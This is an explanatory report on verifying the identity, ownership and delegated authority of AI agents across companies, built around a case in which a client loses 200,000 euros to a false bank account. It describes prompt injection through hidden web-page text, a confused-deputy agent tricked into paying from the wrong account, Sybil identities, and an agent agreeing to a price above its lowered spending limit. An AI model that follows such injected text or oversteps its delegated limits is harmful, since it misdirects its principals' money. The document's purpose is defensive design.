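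A workload identity identifies a running program and replaces a long-lived secret with one that expires quickly. The best-known system is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which Booth and colleagues at NIST list as one way to identify agents. In its usual implementation, SPIRE, a small helper program runs on each of B's machines. When B's agent starts, it requests an identity from the helper. The helper uses the operating system to identify the program making the request, then checks it against rules that B's staff have registered. If they match, B's identity server issues a certificate with the agent's name. The certificate expires within an hour by default, and the helper renews it automatically. A thief who copies the certificate and its secret key can use them only until that certificate expires.

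To accept these certificates, the firm must obtain the public key of B's identity server and agree to rely on it. The firm then learns that B's server recognised the program as the research agent. Copies of an agent usually share one name, so the certificate may not identify which copy handled a request.

Some workload identities are tokens, which a thief or a dishonest relay could reuse. To prevent this, the Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing a method in which the token names a public key and the sender signs a short proof for each request with the matching private key. The token is therefore useless on its own. NIST recommends a similar method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), against the theft of access tokens.

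RFC 9421 instead has the sender sign the HTTP message itself, HTTP being the format web software uses to send requests and responses. The signer chooses which parts to cover, such as the address, the time and a hash of the body. If the signature leaves out the body's hash, it stays valid even if someone changes an account number in the body. The recipient can store the message with its signature and show both to an outsider later.

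Web Bot Auth, another IETF working group, applies RFC 9421 to bots that visit websites. The company behind a bot publishes its public keys on its own domain, and the bot signs its requests so that websites can tell it from impostors. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. The minimum signature covers the website's name and a time limit but not the request body, so a website can recognise the bot but can't detect changes to bank details in the body.

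Also, Web Bot Auth is for requests, and B's answer to the ordering agent is a response. RFC 9421 allows a server to sign responses and to include parts of the original request in what it signs, so that nobody can pass off an old answer as the reply to a new question. The firm would have to ask B specifically to do this.

| Method | What the sender signs | Who issues the key | What survives a relay through another agent | Adoption |
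|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agent card | The card only | The vendor makes its own | The card's signature, if the relay passes on the whole card | Optional in A2A; the Python and JavaScript toolkits support it |
| API key or bearer token | Nothing | The service that accepts it | No proof of the sender, and the relay may be able to reuse the secret | Very common |
| Mutual TLS | The opening exchange of the connection | A certificate authority that both sides accept | Nothing, since the relay opens its own connection | Long established between companies' servers; one of A2A's login options |
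| SPIFFE certificate | The opening exchange of the connection | The vendor's identity server | Nothing | Established inside large companies, less so between companies |
| WIMSE token with proof | A short proof for each request | The vendor's identity server | The token, but the relay cannot make new proofs | An emerging standard |
| Signed HTTP message (RFC 9421) | The parts the sender chooses | The sender makes its own | The signature, if the relay keeps the signed parts unchanged | A finished standard; some web agents use it through Web Bot Auth |

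Relayed messages are especially hard to verify with AI agents because agents seldom pass on text unchanged. Even if C had signed its lookup tool's response, the signature would not match the new answer that B's agent wrote from it. B's agent would have to attach C's original response for the firm to check it. Ordinary software could then compare the account number in C's response with the one in B's answer, without relying on either company's model.

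The firm can use both mutual TLS and signed responses. Mutual TLS would keep out most impostors while the agents are working, and a signed response would provide evidence if the two companies later disagreed about what B's agent had sent. If B agreed to add only one of these to ordinary TLS, the signed response would probably be more useful, because the firm already knows which domain it contacted.

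### Tokens that name the model

An operator may also want to know which model is behind a message. OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, lets a login service issue a signed token that identifies a user to other services. OIDC-A (OpenID Connect for Agents), a 2025 proposal, adds fields for agents, including the agent's model, version and provider.

As with any credential, the signature shows only that the issuer, here the login service, made the statement. The login service normally interacts with the agent only at login, so even an honest and careful issuer can only repeat what B registered. If B replaced its model with a weaker one without updating the registration, the token would still name the old model and carry a valid signature.

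The field that names the model is still useful because it makes the issuer accountable for the claim. If B issues its own tokens and one of them names the wrong model, the firm has a false statement signed by B, which is better evidence than a line on B's website. The model's name alone is only the issuer's claim, but OIDC-A also has an attestation field, which could carry evidence from the machine that ran the agent.

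### An impostor, or B's own agent

These checks might have saved the 200,000 euros, depending on how the impostor worked. An outsider who only wrote B's name in a message would have failed almost any of them. If the ordering agent had contacted B's correct address, the TLS check would have ruled out a reply from anyone else's server.

B's agent might also have sent its answer later, because long tasks in A2A can end with a notification to an address that the client supplies. The firm then receives a connection instead of opening one, so checking B's server certificate no longer helps. A2A requires the sending agent to include a credential and the client to check that the notification refers to a task it is expecting. An impostor would need the address, the task's identifier and the credential. If the firm had accepted notifications without checking the credential, sending a false one would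 have been one of the easiest ways to impersonate B's agent. Ghumare recommends a different secret for each notification address, so that one leak does not expose every task.

A look-alike card would have passed TLS and any signature check that accepted a key named in the card itself. Only a check against B's known key or address would have stopped it. A thief who had stolen the notification secret would have passed if the firm relied on that secret alone, but would have failed a check that required mutual TLS or a signed request. A thief with B's private signing key would have passed those checks too, until the key expired or B revoked it.

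If someone had taken over B's real agent, all the checks would have passed. The card would be genuine, the connection would come from B's servers, and the agent would sign with its own key. Short-lived certificates would not help much, since B's identity server would keep renewing them. SPIRE can compare a program's hash with the expected one before it issues an identity, which would catch an attacker who had replaced the program. But the hash would still match if hidden text on a web page had caused the original program to report a different account.

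The firm therefore needs a rule that applies however well a sender has proved its identity. The obvious one is to phone the supplier, on a number already on file, whenever bank details change. NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start to approve them without reading them, so the firm should reserve these calls for such changes rather than ask staff to confirm every order.

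### Standards still in progress

Several public bodies are working on agent identity, but none has produced a complete method for identifying agents from different companies. NIST took comments on a concept paper by Booth and colleagues from 5 February to 2 April 2026. Booth and colleagues asked what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should last for one task or longer, and how to issue, renew and revoke an agent's keys. They listed SPIFFE, MCP and OpenID Connect among the standards under consideration, but not A2A.

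NIST drew on the 600-plus responses for its August post, which warns against shared credentials and permanent keys. In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series of posts in October. The project's main product is to be a practice guide, with example systems that NIST's cybersecurity centre builds from commercial products. Identiverse's programme for a session on 10 November still described the project as planned. Given the limits of the project's first phase, the guide will probably help the firm more with its own ordering agent than with B's.

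The IETF, which publishes the RFCs, held a session in Vienna on 23 July 2026 to consider whether to form a working group on protocols for agents. The IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) give these results from a show of hands.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
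| Is the need for agents to work together clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The votes were not binding, and the chairs took the charter back to the mailing list for revision. Participants wanted a group but did not agree on what it should do. Few were willing to implement the protocols, which is a warning sign because a protocol is of little use if few companies build it. One participant, Stephen Farrell, suggested waiting for others to show that agents can safely pass complicated permissions to each other. Another, Santosh Pallagatti, asked why the developers of MCP and A2A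 would rebuild their working systems on a new IETF layer.

The proposed IETF group would leave the design of a way to identify agents to WIMSE, Web Bot Auth and the group responsible for OAuth, a standard for granting access. Flanagan reports that identifying agents came up repeatedly in the WIMSE and OAuth groups at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, and also in an exploratory session on tracing delegation between agents. Flanagan found much of the discussion familiar because internet engineers have worked on authentication and accountability for decades.

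At the July session, Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out a gap in this division of work. WIMSE and OAuth deal with credentials for running programs, and those credentials expire. An investigator may need to know months later who was responsible for an agent, and Ihsanullah asked whether any group had taken on recording a lasting owner.

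## Finding the person or company behind an agent

A valid signature shows that someone used a particular key. To recover the 200,000 euros, the purchasing firm also needs the name of a person or company it can write to and, if necessary, sue. Its contract identifies vendor B, but it would have to trace vendor C and the stranger who published the web page. If it cannot trace them, the loss falls on the parties it can identify.

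Somebody has to vouch for the link between a key and its owner, and the firm has to decide whether to believe them. The competing methods differ mainly in who vouches and what they check before doing so.

### Domain names with a public log

The Agent Name Service (ANS) builds an agent's name from a domain name. In `ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com`, the domain is payments.example.com and the agent's version is 1.0.0. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) describes the original design, in which the agent sends its details and public key to a registration authority. The authority validates them, obtains a certificate from a certificate authority and stores the agent's details and certificate in a registry. The current design also uses a transparency log, according to Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, though its specifications are still drafts.

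To look up an agent, the firm's software reads the domain in the agent's name, checks the log to confirm that the registration is current, and has the agent prove that it holds the registered key. This identifies a domain but not the company behind it. Public records often omit the name of a domain's owner, so the firm might need a court order to get it from the company that sold the domain, and a thief would probably have given that company a false name.

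In *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026), the company that owns a domain signs statements about its own agents, instead of relying on an outside authority, and publishes its public keys at a fixed address on that domain. The firm would download B's key, check the signature and expiry date, and confirm that the statement names this agent and covers the task. This works well if the firm already knows which domain is B's, but it doesn't help the firm find out who owns an unfamiliar domain.

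### Company identifiers

A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a company or other legal entity. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) runs the system. GLEIF's *Organizational Identity* (2025) describes the foundation as a Swiss non-profit founded by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, and overseen by 71 regulators. Accredited organisations issue LEIs after checking a company's details, normally against an official company register.

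The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a signed credential that a company can present online. In *AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)*, Hood (2026) explains that these credentials come from Qualified vLEI Issuers. These issuers check that the company has a valid LEI and that the people requesting the credential are authorized to act for it.

When B's agent presents its credentials, the firm's software follows a chain of signatures from the agent to the person who authorised it, then to B, to the issuer and finally to GLEIF. It also checks whether anyone has revoked a credential in the chain. The firm can then look up B's LEI in a public database to find its registered name and address. *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* (Kech, 2026) contrasts this with a hardware key, which can prove that an agent runs on a certain device but not that it represents a licensed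 importer in Rotterdam.

The link from a person to an agent is the least developed part. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes a new credential for it, and GLEIF describes a prototype, Agent-Anchor, that nobody has yet deployed. GLEIF also expects many agents to exist only briefly, which would make it hard for an outside company to issue every credential. In addition, only a small share of the world's companies have an LEI. Kech, who heads GLEIF, counts more than 3.4 million entities with one. If C is a hobbyist who publishes a free tool, C almost certainly doesn't have an LEI.

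### Identifiers that agents create themselves

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its holder creates from its own pair of cryptographic keys, without needing anyone's permission. A public file lists the holder's public keys. Some systems keep this information on a blockchain, a shared database that no single company controls. Because anyone can make a DID, you can't tell from a DID alone who holds it. That information has to come from signed credentials that issuers provide about the DID.

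Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system of this kind in *AgentDID*. An agent's controller (whoever runs it) registers the agent's decentralized identifier (DID) on the Ethereum blockchain. The agent then asks an issuer for credentials. The issuer is supposed to find the controller through a trusted registry or a website with verified ownership, and to get a signed statement from the controller that the agent belongs to it. The issuer also tests the agent's model, tools and abilities.

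1. The firm's agent sends B's agent a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
2. B's agent returns its credentials together with that number, and signs the whole answer.
3. The firm's agent looks up the DID to get the public key, then checks the signature and the number.
4. It checks that each credential comes from an issuer on the firm's own list, describes this agent and has not expired.

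AgentDID then checks the agent's current condition. The agent must complete a small task with its tools before a deadline, and the two agents can compare hashes of their conversation to confirm that neither has lost part of it. These checks could reveal an agent that is overloaded or has lost its memory. B's agent would probably have passed even after reading the thief's web page, because it was still working normally.

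Xu and colleagues tested the system on Sepolia, a practice version of Ethereum. In 100 registrations run one after another, registration took 15.37 seconds and would have cost about $0.88 on the real network. They then ran between 1 and 50 pairs of agents at once, with one agent in each pair checking the other. A full check took about 13.5 seconds regardless of the number of pairs. About 6.5 seconds of that went to the credentials, mostly waiting for the blockchain, and the small task took about as long. That delay is acceptable before a payment of 200,000 euros but not before every message. The test also stopped at 50 pairs, while the system is meant for millions of agents.

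The tests measured speed and cost but not resistance to fraud. Xu and colleagues offer a mathematical proof of security, which assumes that the controller and the issuer do their jobs correctly. In the prototype, the issuer only filled in a template with the applicant's identifier and signed it, so the tests don't show how well a real issuer would establish who controls an agent.

The Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS) also combines DIDs with credentials. The identity-checking company Vouched donated it to an industry body in March 2026. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) sets out three levels. Level 1 accepts identifiers that companies already use, level 2 requires DIDs, credentials for delegated authority and support for revocation, and level 3 adds permanent audit records. An operator should therefore ask for at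 least level 2, where a lookup would check the agent's DID, its credentials and whether anyone has revoked them. KYA-OS is a specification and doesn't issue credentials, so the operator still has to choose which issuers to accept, and those issuers decide what they check.

### Agent IDs and public registers

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and several co-authors propose that the deployer, the company that runs an agent for its customers, issue the agent's ID. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that each ID also link to a description of the system, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that it created or that created it.

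One of its examples is an investigation of scam phone calls. The telephone company records the ID of the agent making each call. After complaints, the police take the IDs to the deployers, with a warrant if necessary. They follow the links between IDs from the calling agents to the agent that created them, then use the deployer's records to find the user's account. Because the deployer can generate IDs automatically, the main check on the user is the one it made when the account was opened, which may only have confirmed an email address. Agents that people run on their own computers have no deployer to issue an ID.

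A public register could cover those agents too. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares linking an agent to a legal identity with licence plates and vehicle registers. EU law already requires providers to enter certain high-risk AI systems in a database. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the database probably leaves out most agents, and that nothing ties a running agent's conduct to its entry. The firm could find a provider's name in the database but could not show that a particular message came from the registered system.

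Other governments have started on registers or IDs. *AI agents must be as accountable as human workers* (Fon, 2026) discusses Singapore's plan for a register of agents for its 150,000 public officers. CPO Magazine's *Estonia Plans Digital IDs for AI Agents for Accountability Purposes* describes a proposal that is not yet complete. China may be further along. Autonomous Signal's podcast *Agent Identity Goes National, Agent Failure Goes Public* (2026) reported that the country's market regulator had published a national standard and issued more than 2,000 IDs.

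### When the issuer is careless

A lookup can succeed even though the issuer has made a mistake.

| Method | A possible mistake | What follows | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service | The authority registers an agent for someone who does not control the domain | An impostor gets a name under B's domain | B, if it watches the public log |
| A domain owner's own statements | The owner lets someone steal its signing key | The thief can vouch for any agent under that domain, but not under others | The owner, if it sees agents it did not create |
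| vLEI | The issuer gives a company's credential to an outsider | The outsider appears to act for a real company | The company or GLEIF |
| AgentDID or KYA-OS | The issuer signs claims that it has not checked | The agent appears to have a controller that it does not have | The supposed controller, perhaps only after a complaint |
| Deployer's ID | The deployer accepts a false name | The trail ends at a false account | An investigator, after the harm |

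GLEIF's *Expanding vLEI Ecosystem* (2025) argues that an attacker would have to compromise several layers of its system, and that some credentials need more than one person's signature. This protects well against the theft of one key, but probably less well against someone who deceives an issuer with forged documents. Neglect is also a risk. *IDs for AI Systems* notes that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing it. Before accepting an issuer's credentials, the firm should ask what the issuer checks, how often it repeats the checks, and whether it will pay for its mistakes.

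### No widely trusted issuer

Companies would get more from these methods if many of them accepted credentials from the same issuers. Reid and colleagues consider the technical standards mature but find no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials. Their closest comparison is Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues website certificates automatically and became nearly universal. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests something similar for people who run their own agents.

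Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a domain, but not who owns it. It usually asks the applicant to put a file on the website or a record in the domain's settings, which a computer can confirm in seconds at almost no cost. A similar service could make it easy to link agents to domains, but the firm still might not know whom to sue. Confirming that a company exists and that an applicant may act for it often takes documents and a person's time, so it is unlikely to become free in the same way.

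Reid and colleagues think a standards body with government funding may be best placed to build the missing service, but none has taken on the task. Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, thinks private companies can currently provide most of what agents need, though governments may still have important roles. Checking legal identity will probably need both companies and governments, since private issuers rely on governments' company registers.

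### One owner with many agents

Even a careful issuer may give one party many identities. This is often legitimate, as B may run thousands of agents. It becomes a problem when others mistake those agents for independent parties. Suppose B had chosen C's tool because 50 agents recommended it. If a thief ran all 50, the recommendations would be worthless. Security researchers call this kind of deception a Sybil attack.

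Creating false identities was easy on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Moltbook did not limit the rate of registration, so one person could have registered millions of agents with a short program. It also had no way to tell an agent from a human using a script. In early 2026 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* counted about 17,000 human owners' accounts behind 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents each. The number of people may be lower, because one person could have had several accounts.

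A registration fee would do little to prevent this. At AgentDID's price of $0.88, 88 identities would cost about $77, which would not deter someone hoping to steal 200,000 euros. Reid and colleagues suggest tying every agent to a verified principal, so that others can see which agents share an owner. They also suggest limiting each person to one root credential, from which all their other credentials would derive. In *Agent Identity Registry System*, Drake (2026) proposes tying identities to physical hardware, which should make large numbers of them expensive. These measures would make fraud harder, but a determined thief could still buy more devices, borrow other people's IDs or set up several companies under different names.

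### How quickly a stolen credential stops working

If someone steals the key behind B's credential, the issuer can revoke the credential, but every company that relies on it then has to learn that it was revoked. Reid and colleagues warn that there is no reliable way to notify them all unless a central provider stays in contact with them. Many systems therefore use credentials that expire quickly.

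If every renewal of a credential replaces its key, a thief who copies the key once can use it only until that credential expires. That is up to a day for a 24-hour credential and up to 5 minutes for a 5-minute one, but the agent has to renew a 5-minute credential 288 times a day (24 × 60 ÷ 5).

| Credential lasts | Longest misuse of a key copied once | Renewals a day for one agent | Renewals a day for 1,000 agents |
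|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 24 | 24,000 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 288 | 288,000 |

An ordinary server can handle 288,000 renewals a day, which is between three and four a second. Dependence on the issuer is a bigger problem, because if the issuer goes offline for ten minutes, every agent with a 5-minute credential loses its proof of identity. Using a blockchain also costs money. If AgentDID replaced an agent's key every 5 minutes, and each replacement cost as much as a registration, the fees would be about $253 a day per agent.

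Short credential lifetimes help much less if the thief stays inside B's systems and can copy each new key. If B takes three days to notice, a 24-hour credential allows up to four days of misuse, and a 5-minute credential still allows three days and 5 minutes. B would then gain more from noticing the theft sooner than from shortening the credential's life.

The firm can also check a credential's current status each time it relies on that credential. ANS, the vLEI and Rodriguez's scheme all provide a way to do this. Each check takes time. If the firm saves time by reusing a copy of the revocation list for an hour, a revoked key can work for up to another hour. A sensible compromise is to rely on the expiry date for routine messages and check the current status before any payment or change of bank details.

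### Exposing the person who uses the agent

A company seldom has a good reason to hide its name from a business partner, but a private individual may have many. Flanagan, writing in December 2026, worries that the information that services exchange to establish trust in an agent could also identify the agent's user. An agent's instructions can reveal much more than a visit to a website. Flanagan's example is someone who wants a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that losing anonymity could endanger people and make whistleblowing harder.

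Supporters of agent IDs reply that an agent can be traceable without revealing its user's name. With selective disclosure, the agent reveals only what a service needs to know, for example that a real person is responsible for the agent. Or a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and reveal it only in a dispute. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares this to internet providers, which can identify a customer for a criminal investigation. An article in AI Frontiers describes a design in which a third-party registry gives agents pseudonyms that work like licence plates. If each service saw a different pseudonym for the same person, services could not easily link that person's activities. If all of a person's agents also shared one pseudonym within a service, that service could see that 88 agents had the same owner without learning who the owner was.

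Sealed identities can leak if the registry that holds them is not secure. Moltbook's open database exposed more than 35,000 email addresses that were supposed to be private. *IDs for AI Systems* warns that governments could force deployers to reveal users, and that the times and details of an agent's activities may identify someone even without a name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* leaves open who should be able to request an identity, and under what conditions.

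A sealed identity is probably enough for most purchases, since a merchant mainly needs to know it can reach someone in a dispute. It gives much less protection to a person whose own government is the threat. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends focusing IDs on agents that make financial transactions or contact people, and still letting agents without IDs use services, perhaps with limits on how much they can do.

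## Tracking authority as one agent hands work to another

Suppose the purchasing firm has confirmed that B's research agent sent the new bank details, and knows which company runs it. The firm still doesn't know whether the agent was authorized to change where the client's money goes. An agent's identity is the same in every request, but its authority depends on who gave it the job and on what terms, and B's job was to look things up.

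### One order, hop by hop

The delegation chain starts when the client authorises the firm to buy. At each later hop, an agent should pass on only the part of its own permission that the next agent needs. It can do this with a token that specifies a scope (the actions allowed), a limit and an expiry time. For the client's order, the tokens might look like this.

| Hop | Scope | Limit | Expires after |
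|---|---|---|---|
| Client to purchasing firm | Find suppliers, order the listed supplies and pay for them | 250,000 euros in total | 30 days |
| Firm to its ordering agent | Research, place and pay for one order with one supplier | 200,000 euros | 24 hours |
| Ordering agent to B's research agent | Look up that supplier's details | No spending | 1 hour |
| B's agent to C's lookup tool | Read that supplier's entry in a company register | One entry, no spending | 5 minutes |
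| Ordering agent to D's payment agent | Pay that supplier for that order | One payment of up to 200,000 euros | 15 minutes |

The ordering agent took an account number from B's answer and gave it to D's agent as the destination for the payment. A thief who took over B's agent could not use its token to order a payment, but could still send back a false account number. Tokens carry permissions down the chain but don't verify the information that comes back up.

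Whether the payment then goes through depends on how the firm worded D's permission. D's agent can pay any account that someone presents as the supplier's if the permission identifies the supplier only by name, but it has to refuse the new account if the permission includes the account number on file. Including that number would have been one of the easiest ways to prevent the loss of the 200,000 euros.

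### OAuth token exchange

The established way to pass permission between services is token exchange, an OAuth extension that the IETF published as RFC 8693. An authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, replaces one token with another. For example, if C's tool has received a token from B's agent and needs one for the company register, it can ask the server to make the exchange.

1. C's tool sends the authorisation server the token it received, which identifies the client as the party it is working for.
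2. It adds a second token that identifies C's tool itself, and names the register as the place where it will use the new token.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether to allow the request.
4. If it does, it issues a new token, ideally with a narrower scope and a shorter life.

The new token can contain a nested record of the agents involved:

```
{
  "sub": "client-83",
  "aud": "company-register",
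  "scope": "read:supplier-4471",
  "exp": 1790000300,
  "act": {
    "sub": "C-lookup-tool",
    "act": {
      "sub": "B-research-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "firm-ordering-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

Here `sub` is the client, `aud` is the service that should accept the token, and `exp` is the expiry time. The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, C's tool, and the `act` fields nested inside it identify the agents that acted earlier.

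*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, requires the recipient to base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor. It calls the earlier actors "informational only", so even if the register distrusts B, it may not refuse the request because B's agent appears in the record. This rule makes sense because the earlier actors did not sign their entries. The server wrote them, and the standard does not require it to check that the two tokens it received belong to the same task. A server that skips this check could attach one task's history to another task's client.

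An operator can exclude certain agents only when the server issues the token. The optional `may_act` field names a party that may act for the client, and the server can refuse anyone else. The operator should also require the second token in step 2. Without it, the new token names only the client, and the register can't detect that an agent is involved.

Token exchange could have solved one of the firm's problems, which was that it did not know C existed. If the firm's server required every caller to identify itself, C's tool would have had to do so to obtain a token. But the register would also have to accept tokens from the firm's server, and both would have to interpret `read:supplier-4471` in the same way. Jones and colleagues leave the companies to arrange this.

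Two IETF drafts try to fill the gaps. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to preserve and check the path from one exchange to the next. The six differ partly in how much of the path they disclose. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe the actors in different kinds of token.

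### Tokens that a holder can narrow

With token exchange, a recipient must trust that the server kept each new token within the limits of the old one. Other designs build that guarantee into the token and let agents narrow its permissions without contacting a server.

Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, do this with a keyed hash, a hash that depends on a secret key as well as on the text. The issuer starts with a secret key K and computes

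s₀ = H(K, identifier)

Whoever holds the token can add a limit, such as "supplier 4471 only", and compute

s₁ = H(s₀, first limit), then s₂ = H(s₁, second limit), and so on

The holder passes on the limits and only the latest value, s₂. The next agent can add a third limit but can't remove the second, because that would require s₁, which nobody can compute from s₂. To check the token, the recipient repeats the whole calculation from the secret key, K. Only someone with K can therefore check a macaroon, and anyone with K can also make new ones. The firm is unlikely to give C the key, so C would have to ask the firm about each token.

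Biscuit, a later design, replaces the keyed hash with digital signatures. The issuer signs the first block of the token, which includes a new public key, and hands over the matching private key with the token. The holder uses that private key to sign the next block of limits, which includes another new public key. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the whole sequence offline. The keys created for each block are temporary, so a block doesn't show which company added it unless that company also signs with its own key. A basic Biscuit token therefore guarantees narrowing, which token exchange doesn't, but lacks token exchange's record of the agents' names.

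With either design, an agent can still pass on its token without narrowing it. If B's agent sent its own token to C's tool, the tool would have access to all the supplier's details for an hour, instead of to one entry for five minutes.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose in *InterSAGE* that signed credentials set an agent's maximum permissions in four stages, from its developer to the running agent. Each stage can only narrow what the previous one allowed, so a mistake in a company's later access rules could not extend the agent's permissions beyond that maximum. The researchers have not yet published performance tests or detailed security proofs.

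*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), a draft for the IETF's WIMSE group, sets out what a solution that works across separate companies would need. A recipient should be able to confirm, without contacting the company that started the chain, that no handoff widened the permission and that no agent changed the name of the principal. It should be able to do this even for a company with which it has no agreement about the particular job. Reece finds that no widely deployed method meets all these requirements, and the draft doesn't choose a method.

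| Method | Who can check the token | What the companies must agree in advance |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | A recipient that trusts the authorisation server | Which servers to accept, and what each scope means |
| Macaroon | Only a holder of the secret key | Who holds that key or answers questions about tokens, and what each limit means |
| Biscuit | Anyone with the issuer's public key | How to obtain the right public key, and what each limit means |
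| Reece's requirements | Any recipient, including one new to the issuer | Nothing about the particular job, but they need a common way to find and confirm keys |

Companies may interpret the same limit differently. If a token allows 200,000 euros, one company may include tax and delivery while another does not. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies define terms such as "place order" and "authorise payment" in their shared agreement. Reece acknowledges that no system removes the risk at first contact, when somebody has to confirm that a key belongs to the real company. After that, signed records can link the company to new keys.

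### An agent talked into misusing its permissions

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its permissions on their behalf. Reid and colleagues describe a case where one agent lacks permission for an action and asks a second agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as a legitimate instruction. They consider language models particularly susceptible to this because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

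Suppose the firm had given D's agent one standing permission to pay from any client's account. An agent working on one client's order could then ask it to pay the bill with another client's money. The request would pass a simple check, because it would come from a known sender and D's agent would be allowed to make payments. Reece separates the question of whether D's agent may make payments from the question of whether the client it is acting for may use that account. Giving the agent all of the client's own permissions would limit it to accounts the client may use, but anyone who hijacked the agent could then do whatever the client could.

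A better remedy is to give D's agent no standing permission and send it a narrow token with each job. But narrow limits also block legitimate work. If the supplier adds 150 euros for delivery, the payment of 200,150 euros fails until someone issues a new token.

Narrow tokens don't stop an agent from misusing a permission it properly holds, as Reece points out. If hidden text on a web page causes D's agent to pay the right supplier twice, only a limit on the number of payments will help. The tokens also offer little protection if the agent can bypass them, for example with a client's saved password, so the firm should remove such passwords from any machine that runs an agent.

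### A spending limit that changed during a negotiation

Permissions can also go out of date. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to 20,000 dollars on server hardware in an online marketplace. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over a few days, during which someone at the company realises the limit should have been 10,000 dollars and lowers it in the company's access system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process, and the law determines whether the deal binds the company.

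The tokens described above can cause the same problem. Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a single event, so revoking the old token does not by default cancel the new one. A token that recipients check offline also keeps its 20,000-dollar limit until it expires, unless they learn of a revocation first. Shorter lifetimes help, as they do with stolen credentials, if the company looks up the current limit at each renewal.

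The most direct remedy is to check the agent's authority again immediately before committing. Reid and colleagues recommend doing so for every privileged action, especially after a delay or a handoff. In their example, one more request to the access system would have returned 10,000 dollars, and the agent could have refused the price. The extra check takes some time, and no deal can close while the access system is down. It also reduces privacy when the recipient makes the check, because the company that issued the permission learns where and when an agent uses it.

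Reece would let recipients keep a local list of revoked permissions and refuse to act if the list is too old. As with revoked credentials, recipients should still run a live check for a large purchase. Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents restate the terms before committing, and that a cooling-off period follow. During that period, the seller may have to hold stock for a buyer who might cancel.

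### Signed purchase mandates

Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the buyer signs limits on the agent in a form that sellers and payment companies can check. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported that more than 60 firms supported the protocol at launch, including Mastercard and PayPal.

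1. The agent drafts the limits, such as the permitted sellers, items and maximum price.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows them to the buyer. If the buyer approves, the software behind the screen signs two "open" mandates, which include the agent's public key.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the seller signs the basket.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates, each with a hash of that basket.
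5. The seller checks the checkout mandates, and the payment companies check the payment mandates. They use ordinary software to confirm that the signatures are valid, the hashes match and the purchase is within the limits, and they return signed receipts.

AP2's design assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. In a sample from its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the mandates allow an agent to buy one pair of trainers from one shop for up to 200 dollars, and expire after an hour. A hijacked agent might buy the trainers at a bad price, but the shop and the payment companies should reject anything over 200 dollars.

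A mandate gives the seller good evidence of what the buyer approved, but it only partly solves the problem of the outdated limit. A mandate signed for 20,000 dollars remains valid for that amount until it expires. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and leaves it to the agent's software to help the buyer manage active mandates. Its list of checks for sellers has no separate step for checking whether the buyer has since changed the limit. For a negotiation lasting several days, the company could sign a new one-day mandate each morning, which would also give someone a regular reason to review the limit.

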